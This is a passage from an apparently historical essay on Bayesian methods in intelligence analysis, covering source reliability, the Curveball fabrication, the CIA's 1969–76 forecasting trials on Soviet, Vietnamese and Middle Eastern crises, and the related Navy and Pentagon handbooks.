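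Tucker argues that the code confuses the parts of Bayes' theorem and fails to combine them. Grades 2 to 5 mostly measure how well a report fits what the service already believed, which belongs in the prior probability. Grade 1 requires confirmation from another source, which is new evidence. The code has no rule for combining the letter and the number, so readers have to decide for themselves how to interpret a B5. Tucker's fix treats reliability as a likelihood, but it also needs the probability that the source would send the report if it were false, which the letter does not provide.

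### When unreliable sources agree

Tucker also argues that several poor sources can produce knowledge that none of them could provide alone. For example, an interviewer might ask a source for a seven-digit code. The source can't remember it and, when pressed, blurts out a number without believing it is correct. A second source, who has had no contact with the first, does the same and gives the same number. The chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million, so coincidence is a very poor explanation.

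Even very weak sources can provide strong evidence when they agree. Suppose two sources each have only a 1 per cent chance of recalling a seven-digit code and otherwise guess at random. Both will recall it one time in 10,000, and two guesses will match about one time in ten million, so if the sources agree, the odds that the number is right are about 1,000 to 1. Agreement is much weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. Seven people guessing at random will all say "yes" to a yes-or-no question slightly less than 1 per cent of the time.

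The argument depends on the sources being independent, and even a very small doubt about that can reverse its conclusion. Tucker notes that both sources might be repeating a familiar telephone number, such as a taxi firm's. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that they both picked up the same wrong number, that explanation is ten times as probable as both recalling the code, and the number is probably wrong.

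Sources can also agree without a common origin because they want the same thing. The losing side in a civil war, hoping for foreign intervention, will tell foreigners that its enemies are weak. Tucker gives the example of the Maronite Christians who, before Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, assured Mossad that Israeli troops would be welcome. Testimony that goes against a source's interests is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

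When sources agree, Tucker wants analysts to ask first whether the agreement needs a common origin at all, then how the information travelled, and only then what the origin was. Suppose two agents, unaware of each other, both report that a country is buying aluminium tubes. The purchase is probably real, but the tubes could be for rockets or for enriching uranium, and more reports of the same purchase would not settle which. Independence here means that the sources passed no information to each other. Two witnesses' accounts can remain independent even if an interviewer got the second to talk by revealing that the first had broken an oath of secrecy, as long as neither knows what the other said.

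### Planted reports

An enemy can fake a source's good record as well as agreement among sources. Tucker describes an adversary who feeds an intelligence service true but unimportant reports through one source, then sends a single damaging lie. A perfect record may even be grounds for suspicion. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy controls a source, that an honest source is right 90 per cent of the time, and that a controlled one sends only true reports until the lie. An honest source would pass 20 checks in a row only 12 per cent of the time, so after a perfect run the chance of enemy control rises from 5 to 30 per cent.

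So far *q* has been the same under both hypotheses, because a source with no connection to events has no reason to favour either. But a government planning an attack has a reason to spread reassuring stories, which makes *q* higher for reports of calm when an attack is coming. Suppose a report that troops are going home on leave would be true in 10 per cent of cases before an attack and 40 per cent otherwise, and that *r* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.1 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, which is evidence against an attack. If deception raises *q* to 0.6 before an attack, the ratio becomes (0.05 + 0.30) ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 1.4, and the report is weak evidence that an attack is coming.

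This reasoning is easy to abuse, because an analyst who can always attribute contrary evidence to deception will never have to change a conclusion. The estimate of how often the enemy would plant a story therefore has to be based on something other than that conclusion.

### Curveball

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany began describing mobile factories that made biological weapons. US intelligence gave him the codename Curveball, and the National Security Archive (2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which had circulated almost 100 of his reports by September 2001. US agencies had previously thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. Their joint estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, relying mainly on Curveball for its claims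 about mobile factories. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the factories had ever existed.

Nobody in the US government had established who he was or whether he could have known these things, and the Germans refused direct access to him. The Pentagon service saw its job as passing information on, and considered a source validated if analysts found the information credible. The CIA's weapons analysts found it credible because it was detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they expected of Iraq. Their confidence in the source therefore came largely from their existing belief in the hypothesis. Zlotnick described the same circular reasoning in analysts who discount evidence because they doubt the hypothesis it supports.

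The fuller formula shows that a hundred reports from one untested man could prove little. Suppose there was an even chance that he was a genuine insider, who would tell this story if and only if the factories existed. Otherwise he was a fabricator seeking asylum, who would tell a story like it one time in four whether or not they existed. The likelihood ratio is then (0.5 + 0.125) ÷ 0.125 = 5. That figure covers all his reports together, because if he was inventing the factories, he was inventing them in every report. Counting the reports as 100 separate items, each as weak as the "buckle" remarks after their discount, would multiply the odds by more than 600 million.

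Evidence about the source could have lowered the figure further. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, and two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001. Analysts set the evidence aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. Suppose they had judged that such a wall was ten times as likely to appear in the images if he was inventing his story as it was if he was genuine. The odds that he was genuine would have fallen from 1:1 to 1:10, and the ratio for everything he had told them from 5 to 1.4.

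The detail in Curveball's account impressed people more than it should have. As Tucker points out, Iraq was less likely to have mobile factories than to have weapons of some kind, so a detailed story from a lone source starts from a lower probability than a vague one. Detail can make up for this only if a liar would be unlikely to produce it. Some CIA officers suspected that Curveball could have found some of his details in published material.

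Tucker also writes that a second independent witness would have made the story nearly certain, and that there wasn't one. But in 2002 analysts believed they had three more sources, each with a single report of mobile facilities. All three proved unsound. The Pentagon had already issued a notice that one of them, who had links to an exile opposition group, was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and the estimate used it. Another later took back his story. The sources' agreement was much weaker evidence than two people naming the same seven-digit number, because the idea of mobile units did not have to come from an insider. UN inspectors had spent years looking for such units and had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".

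Tracing the reports to their origin would have helped by revealing problems in Curveball's own history. His office in Iraq had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began, and travel records put him outside the country at the time in 1998 when he said an accident he witnessed had killed 12 workers. Tucker thinks the trail would have led to political organisations in the West, but the CIA later found no sign that any organisation had directed Curveball and concluded that he had probably wanted permanent asylum.

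US investigators learned this only after the war. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, had presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive calls Curveball the "main source" for the presentation's claims about biological weapons. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and two months later the agency formally declared his reports fabricated and withdrew them.

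## The CIA's trials on live crises, 1969 to 1976

Analysts replayed the Cuban missile crisis in 1967 and the Korean War in 1968, but they already knew how both had ended. To test the method without hindsight, the CIA had to use it on questions that were still open. It applied the method to a possible Soviet attack on China in 1969, a possible North Vietnamese offensive in 1973–74, and then the Middle East and the Sino-Soviet border in reports that ran for years. None of the attacks occurred while analysts were watching for them, which limits what the trials can prove.

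### Six analysts and a possible attack on China

On 30 August 1969 six senior analysts, each from a different CIA office, estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would launch a nuclear attack on China in September. Their answers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Fisk wrote that in arguments over such differences, one analyst would usually accuse another of ignoring crucial facts, and the other would reply that his estimate rested on facts his colleagues had overlooked. They could not settle the matter because nobody had recorded which facts each analyst had considered.

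For the rest of the month the analysts answered the question in two ways each week. For the intuitive track, they read the latest intelligence and re-estimated the probability of war before 29 September. The Bayesian track took more steps:

1. Each analyst listed the events of the past week that had influenced his opinion.
2. The organisers merged the lists into one, trying to include every event without any overlap.
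3. Some analysts denied that events on their colleagues' lists had happened, so each estimated the probability that each event had occurred.
4. Each analyst judged how probable every event would be if the Soviet Union was going to attack in September, and how probable if it was not.
5. A modified form of Bayes' theorem converted these figures into a new probability of war, which became the analyst's starting probability for the next week.

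The list could include things that had not happened. In Fisk's example, Moscow calls up no reservists for a week. An analyst who expects a call-up before an attack would count that as evidence against an attack.

The Soviet Union did not attack. In October Fisk compared the two tracks.

| Analyst | Probability of attack, 30 August | Bayesian track during September |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Below intuitive track |
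| B | 85% | Above intuitive track |
| C | 40% | Below intuitive track |
| D | 25% | Below intuitive track |
| E | 35% | Below intuitive track |
| F | 20% | Below intuitive track |

Fisk judged the methods by "retrospective superiority", meaning which set of probabilities an official would in hindsight rather have acted on. Since no attack came, lower probabilities were better, and the formula did better for five of the six analysts. Researchers had used the same criterion in dozens of earlier experiments, and the Bayesian method had done better in most of those too.

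This is weak evidence, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose the formula gave an analyst a 10 per cent probability of attack and his intuition gave 30 per cent. A quiet month has a probability of 0.9 if the first figure is right and 0.7 if the second is, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the formula is about 1.3, hardly more than the ratio for the Israeli finance minister's remark. An attack would have given a ratio of 3 in favour of intuition, so it would take more than four quiet outcomes to offset one attack. Five analysts also don't count as five tests, because they were all forecasting the same event. A fixed forecast of 1 per cent every week would probably have beaten all six analysts' intuition without using any intelligence.

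The deadline also favoured any method that lowered the odds quickly, because an attack before the end of September became less probable with every quiet day. An analyst who did not allow for the passing time would have kept his estimate too high, however he interpreted the evidence.

The table suggests another explanation. All five analysts whose Bayesian track was lower had started at 40 per cent or less, and the only one whose Bayesian track was higher had started at 85. The formula may have corrected the analysts' conservatism, but the same pattern would appear if the formula exaggerated whatever they already thought. Overlapping events on the master list could have that effect, and Fisk acknowledged that the organisers sometimes had trouble keeping the entries independent. Advocates of the method had expected the Bayesian track to be closer than the intuitive one to the actual outcome,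 whatever that was, but Analyst B's was further from it all month.

B remained an outlier in large part because of the starting odds. B started at 85 per cent, or odds of nearly 6 to 1 in favour of an attack, while A and F started at odds of 1 to 4. If all the analysts had agreed on the likelihoods for every event, the formula would have kept B's odds about 23 times as high as A's until the end of the month.

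Fisk published the results in 1972 and did not conclude that the method produced better forecasts. He wrote that Bayes' theorem is certainly true, but that repeatedly applying it to analysts' guesses will not necessarily produce better warnings.

### Waiting for an offensive in Vietnam

The Vietnam War continued after the Paris agreement of January 1973 ended direct American participation. US agencies expected North Vietnam to resume large-scale fighting eventually but disagreed about when. They defined a "major offensive" as a countrywide attack on the scale of 1968 or 1972, or attacks of similar intensity in one or two regions. William Stearman of the National Security Council staff sent their October estimate to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger. The agencies thought it "a close choice" whether an offensive would come in the dry season ending in May 1974. Stearman put the chances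 at better than even in *North Vietnamese Intentions* (1973).

Four weeks later the agencies reviewed the prospects of an offensive again and still disagreed. War had broken out in the Middle East, and the US government was in political trouble at home. According to the updated *Short-Term Prospects for Vietnam* (1973), officials who already expected an offensive thought these distractions would encourage Hanoi, while those who did not expect one thought they were not enough to change its plans.

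At about this time the CIA's director, William Colby, suggested trying Bayesian analysis, and his suggestion led to the first major project of the agency's new staff for political methods, which Richards Heuer later headed. In *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978), Heuer recalled that the analysts whose help the staff needed usually ranged from sceptical to hostile at first, but that telling them the director liked the work "opened many doors—and minds."

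The Office of Political Research set up a panel of CIA specialists on Vietnam in late 1973. In February 1974 the United States Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the intelligence agencies sat, ordered a parallel panel open to analysts from every agency. Both panels issued weekly reports until 13 June. The members never met. They submitted evidence to a coordinator, who combined it into one list for each member to rate. This took most members between half an hour and two hours a week. The reports gave the spread and central tendency of the analysts' probabilities, listed the evidence, and added only a sentence or two on trends.

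The CIA (1974) reviewed the project that August in *A Critique of the Experimental CIA and USIB Bayesian Analysis of Vietnam*, drawing on responses from several dozen participants and readers. In the early weeks, several analysts complained that the formula gave lower probabilities than they were comfortable with. One or two weeks later, their own estimates had also fallen, and most were comfortable with the lower figures. Looking back, none thought the calculated probabilities had differed significantly from their intuition.

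The reviewers took the lag as support for the claim that the formula overcomes analysts' natural conservatism, and that interpretation fits the Michigan experiments. But the analysts could see the calculated figures in print every week, and the CIA panel's report listed their names beside the figures. Some may have moved towards the formula's answer because they had grown used to it rather than because the evidence had persuaded them. To distinguish these explanations, the agency would have needed a similar group that read the same evidence but never saw the calculations.

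The calculated and intuitive judgments were also less separate than they look. Reports seldom mention that nothing has changed, so a quiet week left an analyst's calculated probability unchanged, even if the quiet had changed the analyst's mind. The reviewers wrote that the analysts compensated with "a sort of internal weighting process" when they assigned their likelihood ratios. In other words, they let their overall sense of the situation influence ratios that were supposed to measure single items. This may have made the final figures more sensible, but it also makes the agreement between formula and intuition less impressive.

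Conventional analysts had no such difficulty using the absence of activity as evidence. The CIA's *The Likelihood of a Major North Vietnamese Offensive Against South Vietnam* (1974), a joint estimate of 23 May, relied heavily on it. North Vietnam was not mobilising its population or taking civil defence measures, and in the South there was a marked absence of tactical deployments and of briefings for party workers. Analysts could have included such absences in the Bayesian lists, as they could in 1969, but the Vietnam panels had no formal procedure for doing so.

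### The offensive that came after the trial

No major offensive took place before the panels stopped work, so the reviewers conceded that they could not tell whether the method would have given early warning of one. The calculated probabilities had started from an even split among the agencies and moved in the right direction. As with China, though, a method biased towards "no" would have done the same.

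In the May estimate, the agencies judged an offensive unlikely in 1974. Their "best judgment" was that there would be none in the first half of 1975 either, though they saw a substantial risk. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought this "unduly optimistic" and put the chances of an offensive in early 1975 at even or better. The Air Force's intelligence chief and the Atomic Energy Commission's representative agreed with him.

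In December 1974 the agencies expected much heavier fighting in the coming months, but they thought an all-out offensive was unlikely that dry season and would probably not come before early 1976. North Vietnamese forces attacked in the central highlands in March 1975, and Saigon fell on 30 April. The December estimate is in the same declassified file as *Disposition of Sensitive GVN-USG Documents* (1975), a memo Colby sent to Kissinger that June about secret papers left behind when South Vietnam collapsed.

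The panels disbanded nine months before the attack that would have tested their estimates. Those estimates covered only the period up to about 30 June 1974, when the weather would change the odds of an attack. A low probability in June therefore reflected how little of the dry season was left, and was not much of a guide to Hanoi's plans for the next one. The agencies expected Hanoi to reassess its strategy that summer or autumn, just after the weekly reports ended. The reviewers thought an estimate each week of the odds over the next 30 or 90 days would have served policymakers better.

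No one can know whether a panel that kept going would have foreseen the offensive, but there are reasons to doubt it. Schweitzer thought the method suitable only for activities that produce preliminary signs, and in May the agencies had warned that Hanoi's forces were already so well prepared that the usual signs might give very little notice. In December they believed that Hanoi would decide how many of its reserve divisions to send south according to how the fighting went. If they were right, for much of the winter there was no decision to detect. Reports of supplies and men moving south would have been almost as probable before a limited campaign as before an all-out one, so each would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The panel's conclusion would then have depended mostly on its starting odds, and a panel that shared the Defense Intelligence Agency director's view would have given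 a much stronger warning than one that shared the majority's.

### The Middle East and Sino-Soviet reports

The Office of Political Research then produced two longer series. One, begun in the summer of 1974, tracked the chance of hostilities between the Soviet Union and China. The other covered the Middle East from that autumn until June 1976, when the civil conflict in Lebanon overshadowed Arab-Israeli questions. Schweitzer found the Middle East the hardest of the three subjects and its results the least satisfying.

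He gave equal credit for the reports' success to an adaptation of the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a statistical summary of the group's anonymous answers, and then answer again. This gives them some of the benefit of a group without the effects of rank, rivalry or forceful personalities. In the CIA's version, the analysts saw an anonymous list of evidence rather than opinions. The published report showed the average probability of each hypothesis and the range around it. The office did not ask the analysts to converge.

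In each round, analysts sent in their items on the first day and their ratings by the next. Drawing the charts and printing usually took two more days, so the reports were at least three days old when readers received them. This delay matters little when the question covers the next 30 days and not much is happening, but it would have made the reports useless in a fast-moving crisis. Schweitzer accepted that the procedure was too cumbersome for such a crisis. The reviewers of the Vietnam project had also pointed out that in a crisis the best-qualified analysts would be too busy with ordinary reporting to rate evidence for a panel. They hoped an interactive computer program might solve the problem.

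The office also simplified the treatment of doubtful sources. Instead of rating reliability separately, as in the 1967 model, analysts adjusted the likelihoods to reflect their doubts. A report that would get 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another if it were certainly true might get 0.6 and 0.5 if its source were doubtful. This saved work but made disagreements harder to trace, because a coordinator looking at 0.6 and 0.5 could not tell whether the analyst distrusted the source or thought the event was weak evidence.

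Some analysts found it easy to use numbers, others had to work at it every time, and a few kept giving unrealistic probabilities. Schweitzer's only remedies were to choose participants carefully, watch their ratings, retrain them often with sample items and replace those who did not improve.

### Predicting non-events

Schweitzer claimed that the reports had "successfully predicted non-events". The evidence did not support any of the hypotheses of hostilities, and no hostilities occurred. He argued that the useful measure in such cases is how early the probabilities shift from uncertainty to a strong expectation of peace, and that the calculated figures did this sooner than the analysts' intuition. This measure has the same weakness as Fisk's comparison, because when no hostilities occur it favours any method that moves quickly towards predicting peace. Schweitzer saw the difficulty, and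 wrote that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until one of the feared events took place.

A long series of non-events is more informative than a single one. The Middle East reports ran for about 20 months. If the probability of hostilities had been 30 per cent in each 30-day period, the top of the analysts' usual starting range, the chance of 20 quiet periods in a row would have been less than one in 1,000. At 10 per cent it would have been 12 per cent, and at 5 per cent about 36 per cent. The quiet record is therefore good evidence that probabilities around 30 per cent would have been too high if the analysts had kept to them. It is only weak evidence for 1 per cent over 5 per cent, because a constant 1 per cent risk would have produced such a run only a little over twice as often. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat the periods as independent,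 when a calm month tends to follow a calm month.

The wording of the hypotheses made any such score hard to calculate. The Middle East analysts estimated the probability that Syria or Israel *planned* to attack within 30 days, and a government can plan an attack and then drop it. At times the estimated probability of hostilities rose and fell back without a war. Schweitzer would not call those estimates wrong, because the event might well have happened if other things had coincided. That is fair for any single forecast, since something with a 10 per cent chance happens one time in ten, but it also means that no outcome of a single round could have counted against the method.

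Later Sino-Soviet reports used wording that was easier to check. The CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1977), the twenty-third report in the series, gave the probabilities that, within six months, the Soviet Union "will undertake a nuclear strike" on Chinese strategic targets or launch a large conventional attack. Other hypotheses were a limited cross-border attack bigger than the clashes of 1969 and a deliberate policy of provocation. All the probabilities of hostilities were very low. Another set of charts applied the method to possible improvements in relations, such as an effort to settle the border dispute or restore ties between the two communist parties. The charts showed separate averages for the CIA's Soviet specialists and its China specialists, so readers could see whether the groups disagreed.

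The 14 items of evidence in that report show how hard it was to keep entries separate. In May 1977 the Soviet Foreign Ministry handed the Chinese chargé d'affaires a note protesting anti-Soviet propaganda. The note appears in an item on Soviet statements generally, in another on the note and its publication, and in a third on the chargé's claim to have rejected it after a heated argument. Two more items cover a speech by a Chinese vice-premier and a newspaper article that elaborated on it. Analysts were told to rate only one of any items they thought overlapped, so the result depended on each analyst noticing the overlap. Missing it here would have done little harm, because insults were so routine that they hardly helped distinguish peace from war.

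### Analysts who steered their own results

An analyst who rates one item at a time can still aim for a particular final probability. Schweitzer called this manipulation and said that it was rare but did happen. Suppose an analyst's calculated probability of war has fallen to 5 per cent and he wants it to be 20. He needs to multiply his odds by about 4.75, which he can do over ten items by raising each likelihood ratio by 17 per cent. For example, he could rate an item's probability as 0.70 if war is coming and 0.60 if it is not, when his honest rating would be 0.60 for both. Changes this small would not make any single rating look odd.

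The reviewers of the Vietnam project had looked for a related problem, pressure to conform to the group, and thought the project had avoided it. They credited the senior analysts' independence and the participants' focus on single items rather than on the likelihood of an offensive. But Schweitzer later wrote that charts in the office's early studies identified each participant's Bayesian line, and that some participants manipulated their ratings when they felt uneasy about where the line was going. The CIA panel on Vietnam had published a chart of this kind. The interagency panel had left the names off because several agency heads preferred anonymity.

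To solve this, Schweitzer gave the analysts another outlet. The main charts showed only the group's average and range, but a separate chart had a named line for each participant's hunches on a related question, made without any calculation. There an analyst could be as hawkish or dovish as he liked. Schweitzer reported that this had almost entirely solved the problem, and that the hunches were a useful indicator. Analysts disagreed persistently about the level of danger, but their lines tended to rise and fall together. The 1977 report still had such a chart, on which participants marked the level of Sino-Soviet tension on a scale that put August 1969 at 70.

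One drawback of Schweitzer's arrangement was that analysts were publicly accountable for their hunches but not for the judgments that went into the formula. Most readers of the Vietnam reports had wanted names, and supporters of naming argued that analysts judged more carefully when they were individually accountable. Opponents thought that names led readers to follow personalities instead of the evidence. The arrangement removed the public reason for steering, but an analyst who privately distrusted the result could still adjust his next ratings, as the Michigan students seem to have done when they could see the computer's odds. The office kept separate figures for each participant, so it could have looked for this by checking whether an analyst's ratios shifted after his line had moved a long way.

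### What the records were good for

Fisk thought the most promising result of the 1969 experiment was "a kind of accounting system for intelligence analysis." Before the experiment, nobody could say why one analyst's estimate was four times another's. Afterwards, their ratings of the evidence showed where they differed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September 1969, Analyst B treated the visit as irrelevant to the chance of war, while Analyst E saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Suppose E thought the visit was five times as likely if no attack was coming as if one was. If E still had his starting probability of 35 per cent, the visit would have lowered it to about 10, while B would have stayed at 85. An official could then ask both analysts about the visit, a much narrower question than whether war was coming. Fisk did not say which of them had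 judged the visit better.

In the Vietnam project, analysts who concentrated on supplies and troop movements tended to rate the chance of an offensive much higher than those who followed politics. A conventional estimate usually blends such views into agreed wording or puts them in a footnote, as in May 1974. The weekly chart showed readers the full spread of views, but not which group to believe.

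Schweitzer was surprised by how little overlap there was among the items that different analysts submitted to the shared lists of evidence, which suggests that each would otherwise have missed much of what the others thought important. Vietnam analysts sometimes learned through the list of reports that they would otherwise have received later or not at all. Analyst E of the 1969 experiment wrote that exchanges between offices were normally unsystematic, and that the meetings had exposed participants to lines of analysis of which they were "dimly if at all aware." In the Vietnam project, however, the coordinators could not always tell whether analysts had read the original report or were rating a two-sentence summary of it.

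These benefits do not all depend on Bayes' theorem. Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, saw a draft of the Vietnam review and said that one of the method's principal advantages for him was confidence that each analyst had explicitly judged each piece of evidence. He added that this was "not peculiar to the Bayesian approach". A coordinator could also get such judgments by circulating a list and asking analysts to mark each item as important or unimportant. Bayes' theorem adds the requirement that the judgments be comparable across analysts and combine into a stated conclusion. Schweitzer thought it "just possible" that the reports owed much of their success to their brevity and charts, rather than to the validity of the technique.

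Schweitzer expected the archive to be most valuable after an attack, when investigators could use it to see which indicators had appeared first, what evidence analysts had missed or misread, and when the plotted probabilities had begun to change. No such record existed for the crucial months before the fall of Saigon.

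## The 1975 handbook and how far the method spread

In 1975, while its reports on the Middle East and the Sino-Soviet border were still appearing, the Office of Political Research turned its method into a manual for CIA analysts, the *Handbook of Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. Tucker cites two pages of the handbook in *From Unreliable Sources* but does not describe its procedure, so the best guide to what the handbook taught is the office's own work at the time.

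In August 1974 Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, read the office's draft review of the Vietnam project and found that it did not discuss what should come next. He saw little point in testing new techniques and then doing nothing with them, so he asked for a section on the kinds of problem that suited the method and how to recognise them. The handbook may have been partly a response to Proctor, though this is a guess based on the dates.

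### What the handbook probably taught

The office changed its procedure between 1974 and 1976. The Vietnam panels judged one likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and estimated the chance of an offensive before a fixed date. By 1976, Schweitzer's analysts were giving a separate likelihood under each of four hypotheses, over a 30-day window that moved forward with each report. The handbook came between these two versions. In both, analysts begin with a list of hypotheses and starting probabilities, rate each item of evidence separately, and use the formula to revise the probabilities.

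Tucker cites pages 19–20 when discussing analysts who cannot determine, or cannot agree on, how reliable their information is. In the 1967 model, such analysts would have given different reliability ratings. By 1976, each analyst allowed for doubts about a source when choosing the likelihoods. Analysts could disagree under either arrangement, because the office could calculate a separate probability for each of them and show the spread.

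Tucker thinks analysts sometimes don't need to agree. In the example of the two independent sources who name the same seven-digit code, one analyst thinks each source has a 90 per cent chance of knowing the code, and the other thinks the chance is 10 per cent. Both assume that a source who doesn't know will guess. Even the more doubtful analyst should put the odds that the number is right above 100,000 to 1.

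The disagreement matters much more when the question is whether war is coming. If the same two sources both answer "yes", and an ignorant source is equally likely to say yes or no, the trusting analyst moves from even odds to 99.7 per cent and the sceptic only to 60. Warning questions are usually yes-or-no questions like this one, so disagreements about sources will still affect a panel's estimates of war.

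### The Navy's manual of 1967

Before the CIA handbook, Blunt and colleagues wrote a study for the US Navy's research office. They proposed Bayes' theorem as the core of a formal method for all kinds of military intelligence, and introduced it through ordinary logic. If every airfield project uses heavy equipment, and surveillance establishes that a site will use none, the site cannot be an airfield. If heavy equipment does turn up, an airfield becomes more credible but not certain. Bayes' theorem gives the size of that increase, which depends on how many of the other possible projects would also need the equipment.

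Their examples cover estimating a quantity as well as choosing among rival answers. An analyst thinks an object, perhaps a submarine, is about 100 units long, with a 1 per cent chance that it is shorter than 50 and a 1 per cent chance that it is longer than 150. On a bell curve, that is a standard deviation of about 21.5. A sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 then measures the length as 90. The theorem weights each figure by its precision, and the new estimate is 90.2, with a standard deviation of about 3. The sensor reading has almost entirely replaced the analyst's guess, which few political reports are precise enough to do.

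Blunt and colleagues named three obstacles: setting up the hypotheses, finding the numbers and handling items of evidence that depend on one another. The first two make each other worse. A Navy analyst who asks only whether a sonar contact is a submarine must judge how probable each signal would be if it were not, which covers whales, shoals of fish and wrecks. A metal wreck and a shoal of fish affect a magnetic detector quite differently. Splitting "not a submarine" into separate hypotheses solves this but requires more numbers. With 50 hypotheses and 25 items of evidence, someone has to supply 1,250 likelihoods and 50 starting probabilities. Schweitzer's four hypotheses would have needed 100 likelihoods for the same number of items.

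### The Pentagon's handbook for decision-makers

The Defense Department paid for a separate line of manuals. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency hired Decisions and Designs, a Virginia firm. The firm's staff included Lawrence Phillips, who had run the Michigan experiment on newspaper editors. Kelly, Peterson and colleagues reported in *Decision Theory Research* (1974) that the firm had finished the first printing of a *Handbook for Decision Analysis* in November 1973 and that the Defense Intelligence School was already teaching from it.

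The firm also helped the Defense Intelligence Agency prepare twelve weekly forecasts of a North Vietnamese offensive. Each covered the next 90 days, the kind of moving window that the CIA's reviewers later wished they had used. Kelly and colleagues observed that analysts who judged likelihood ratios without seeing the resulting odds tended to give ratios that did not match their true opinions. Edwards had instead advised hiding the odds, so that people would not adjust their ratios to reach a total that looked sensible. He trusted the ratios more than the analyst's overall opinion. Kelly and colleagues treated that opinion as the standard, in which case the formula can record it but has little chance of correcting it.

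*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977) is a later version written for decision-makers and their staffs. Decision analysis goes beyond the CIA's reports, which stopped at the probability of war, by combining probabilities with the value of each possible outcome to show which choice is best on average. The book ends with a long dialogue in which an analyst helps a task force commander work through a decision.

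An early example is a defence contractor deciding whether to bid for a contract. The handbook draws the problem as a branching diagram, with a square for each choice the contractor makes and a circle for each uncertain event. The analyst works backwards from the outcomes, averaging them at each circle, weighted by their probabilities, and keeping the best option at each square.

An invented example shows how this leads to the value of information. Suppose a bid costs $1 million, winning would leave a net profit of $4 million, and the chance of winning is 30 per cent. Bidding is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.5 million on average, compared with nothing for not bidding, so the contractor should bid. A contractor who knew the result beforehand would bid only when it would win, which is worth 0.3 × 4 = $1.2 million on average. Perfect information would therefore be worth the difference, $0.7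 million.

Real information is imperfect, so analysts use Bayes' theorem to calculate its value. Suppose an informant predicts the result correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether the bid would win or lose. A forecast of success raises the chance of winning from 30 to 63 per cent. A forecast of failure lowers it to about 10 per cent, and a bid would then lose money on average. A contractor who follows the informant makes $0.82 million on average, so the informant is worth $0.32 million. Even a highly accurate informant would be worth nothing if the forecasts could never change the contractor's decision.

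Kelly and colleagues had applied the same principle to intelligence budgets in 1974, arguing that intelligence is useful only as far as it improves decisions. In one case they examined how the value of a collection system would vary with the probability of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile effort. The principle is hard to apply to a weekly report on the risk of war, because the report goes to many officials who face different choices, some of which the analysts may not know about.

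Barclay and colleagues also teach hierarchical inference, in which evidence bears on a hypothesis through one or more intermediate levels. The analyst estimates how probable each level is given the one above it and calculates the effect on the hypothesis. Schum applied the same reasoning to witnesses. The method matters most when several reports concern one intermediate activity.

For example, suppose a supply build-up has a probability of 0.9 before an offensive and 0.3 otherwise. Reports of heavy truck traffic and of new fuel dumps each have a probability of 0.8 if there is a build-up and 0.2 if there is not. Each report alone favours an offensive by a ratio of about 1.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.8, but taking into account that both reports depend on the build-up gives 2.6. Ten such reports would multiply to nearly 800. However, the reports can only establish that the build-up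 is real, so their combined ratio cannot exceed 3, the ratio for a build-up that the analyst had seen in person.

Analysts on the CIA panels could allow for this only by combining reports into one item or leaving some unrated. The hierarchical method keeps every report, but analysts must first agree on a structure and then supply more probabilities.

### One method among seven

Bayesian analysis was one part of a wider attempt to bring academic methods into political analysis. Heuer's collection on the CIA's experiments, *Quantitative Approaches to Political Intelligence* (1978), includes a Bayesian chapter on the Middle East alongside chapters on six other techniques. Some contributors used regression, which measures how one quantity varies with others, to relate left-wing voting in France to economic conditions. Others analysed the content of Soviet texts to measure support for Leonid Brezhnev,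 compared countries' votes in the United Nations, or built a database of terrorist incidents.

The collection's opening chapter, on adapting such methods to government, has the same title as a paper by Heuer that the US Army War College published in 1978. Senior officials supported the Bayesian work. According to the CIA's review of the Vietnam project, the director and others commended the analysts whose names appeared on the weekly graph for stating their judgments openly. It is not known how many analysts would have taken part without that support.

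### Why the method stayed marginal

The 1974 reviewers and Schweitzer were candid about the method's limits, and their papers help explain why it covered so few questions. But they were writing while the work was still going on, so they could not explain why the reports stopped. Any explanation is partly conjecture.

The best-documented limit is that few questions suit the method. Schweitzer required distinct outcomes, a fairly rich flow of evidence and an activity that gives advance signs. He wrote that the method would be useless for predicting which military leaders would be in Cairo on a given day. He also warned that the results become very sensitive to each item when evidence is sparse. One badly judged ratio distorts the odds by the same factor however many items there are, but a longer list usually has more sound evidence to outweigh it.

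His favourite example of the method's success outside intelligence was from 1963, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used Bayes' theorem to settle who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, the essays published in support of the US Constitution. They counted how often words such as "upon" and "whilst" appeared in the known writings of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, and the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to Madison. They had two candidates, thousands of words to count and no deadline, and intelligence analysts seldom have any of these advantages.

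Yet the chance of a Sino-Soviet war did suit the method by Schweitzer's standards, and the question remained relevant after the decade ended. Poor fit explains why there were few Bayesian reports, but it does little to explain why the agency gave up a series it had already established on a suitable question.

The reports were also too slow for a crisis, partly because of the equipment. In 1967 Blunt and colleagues had imagined an analyst working at a computer screen, and in 1974 the CIA was considering an interactive program, but in 1976 Schweitzer still described computer assistance only as a possibility. Later computers could have done the clerical work in seconds, so if slowness had been the main obstacle, the method would probably have returned when they arrived.

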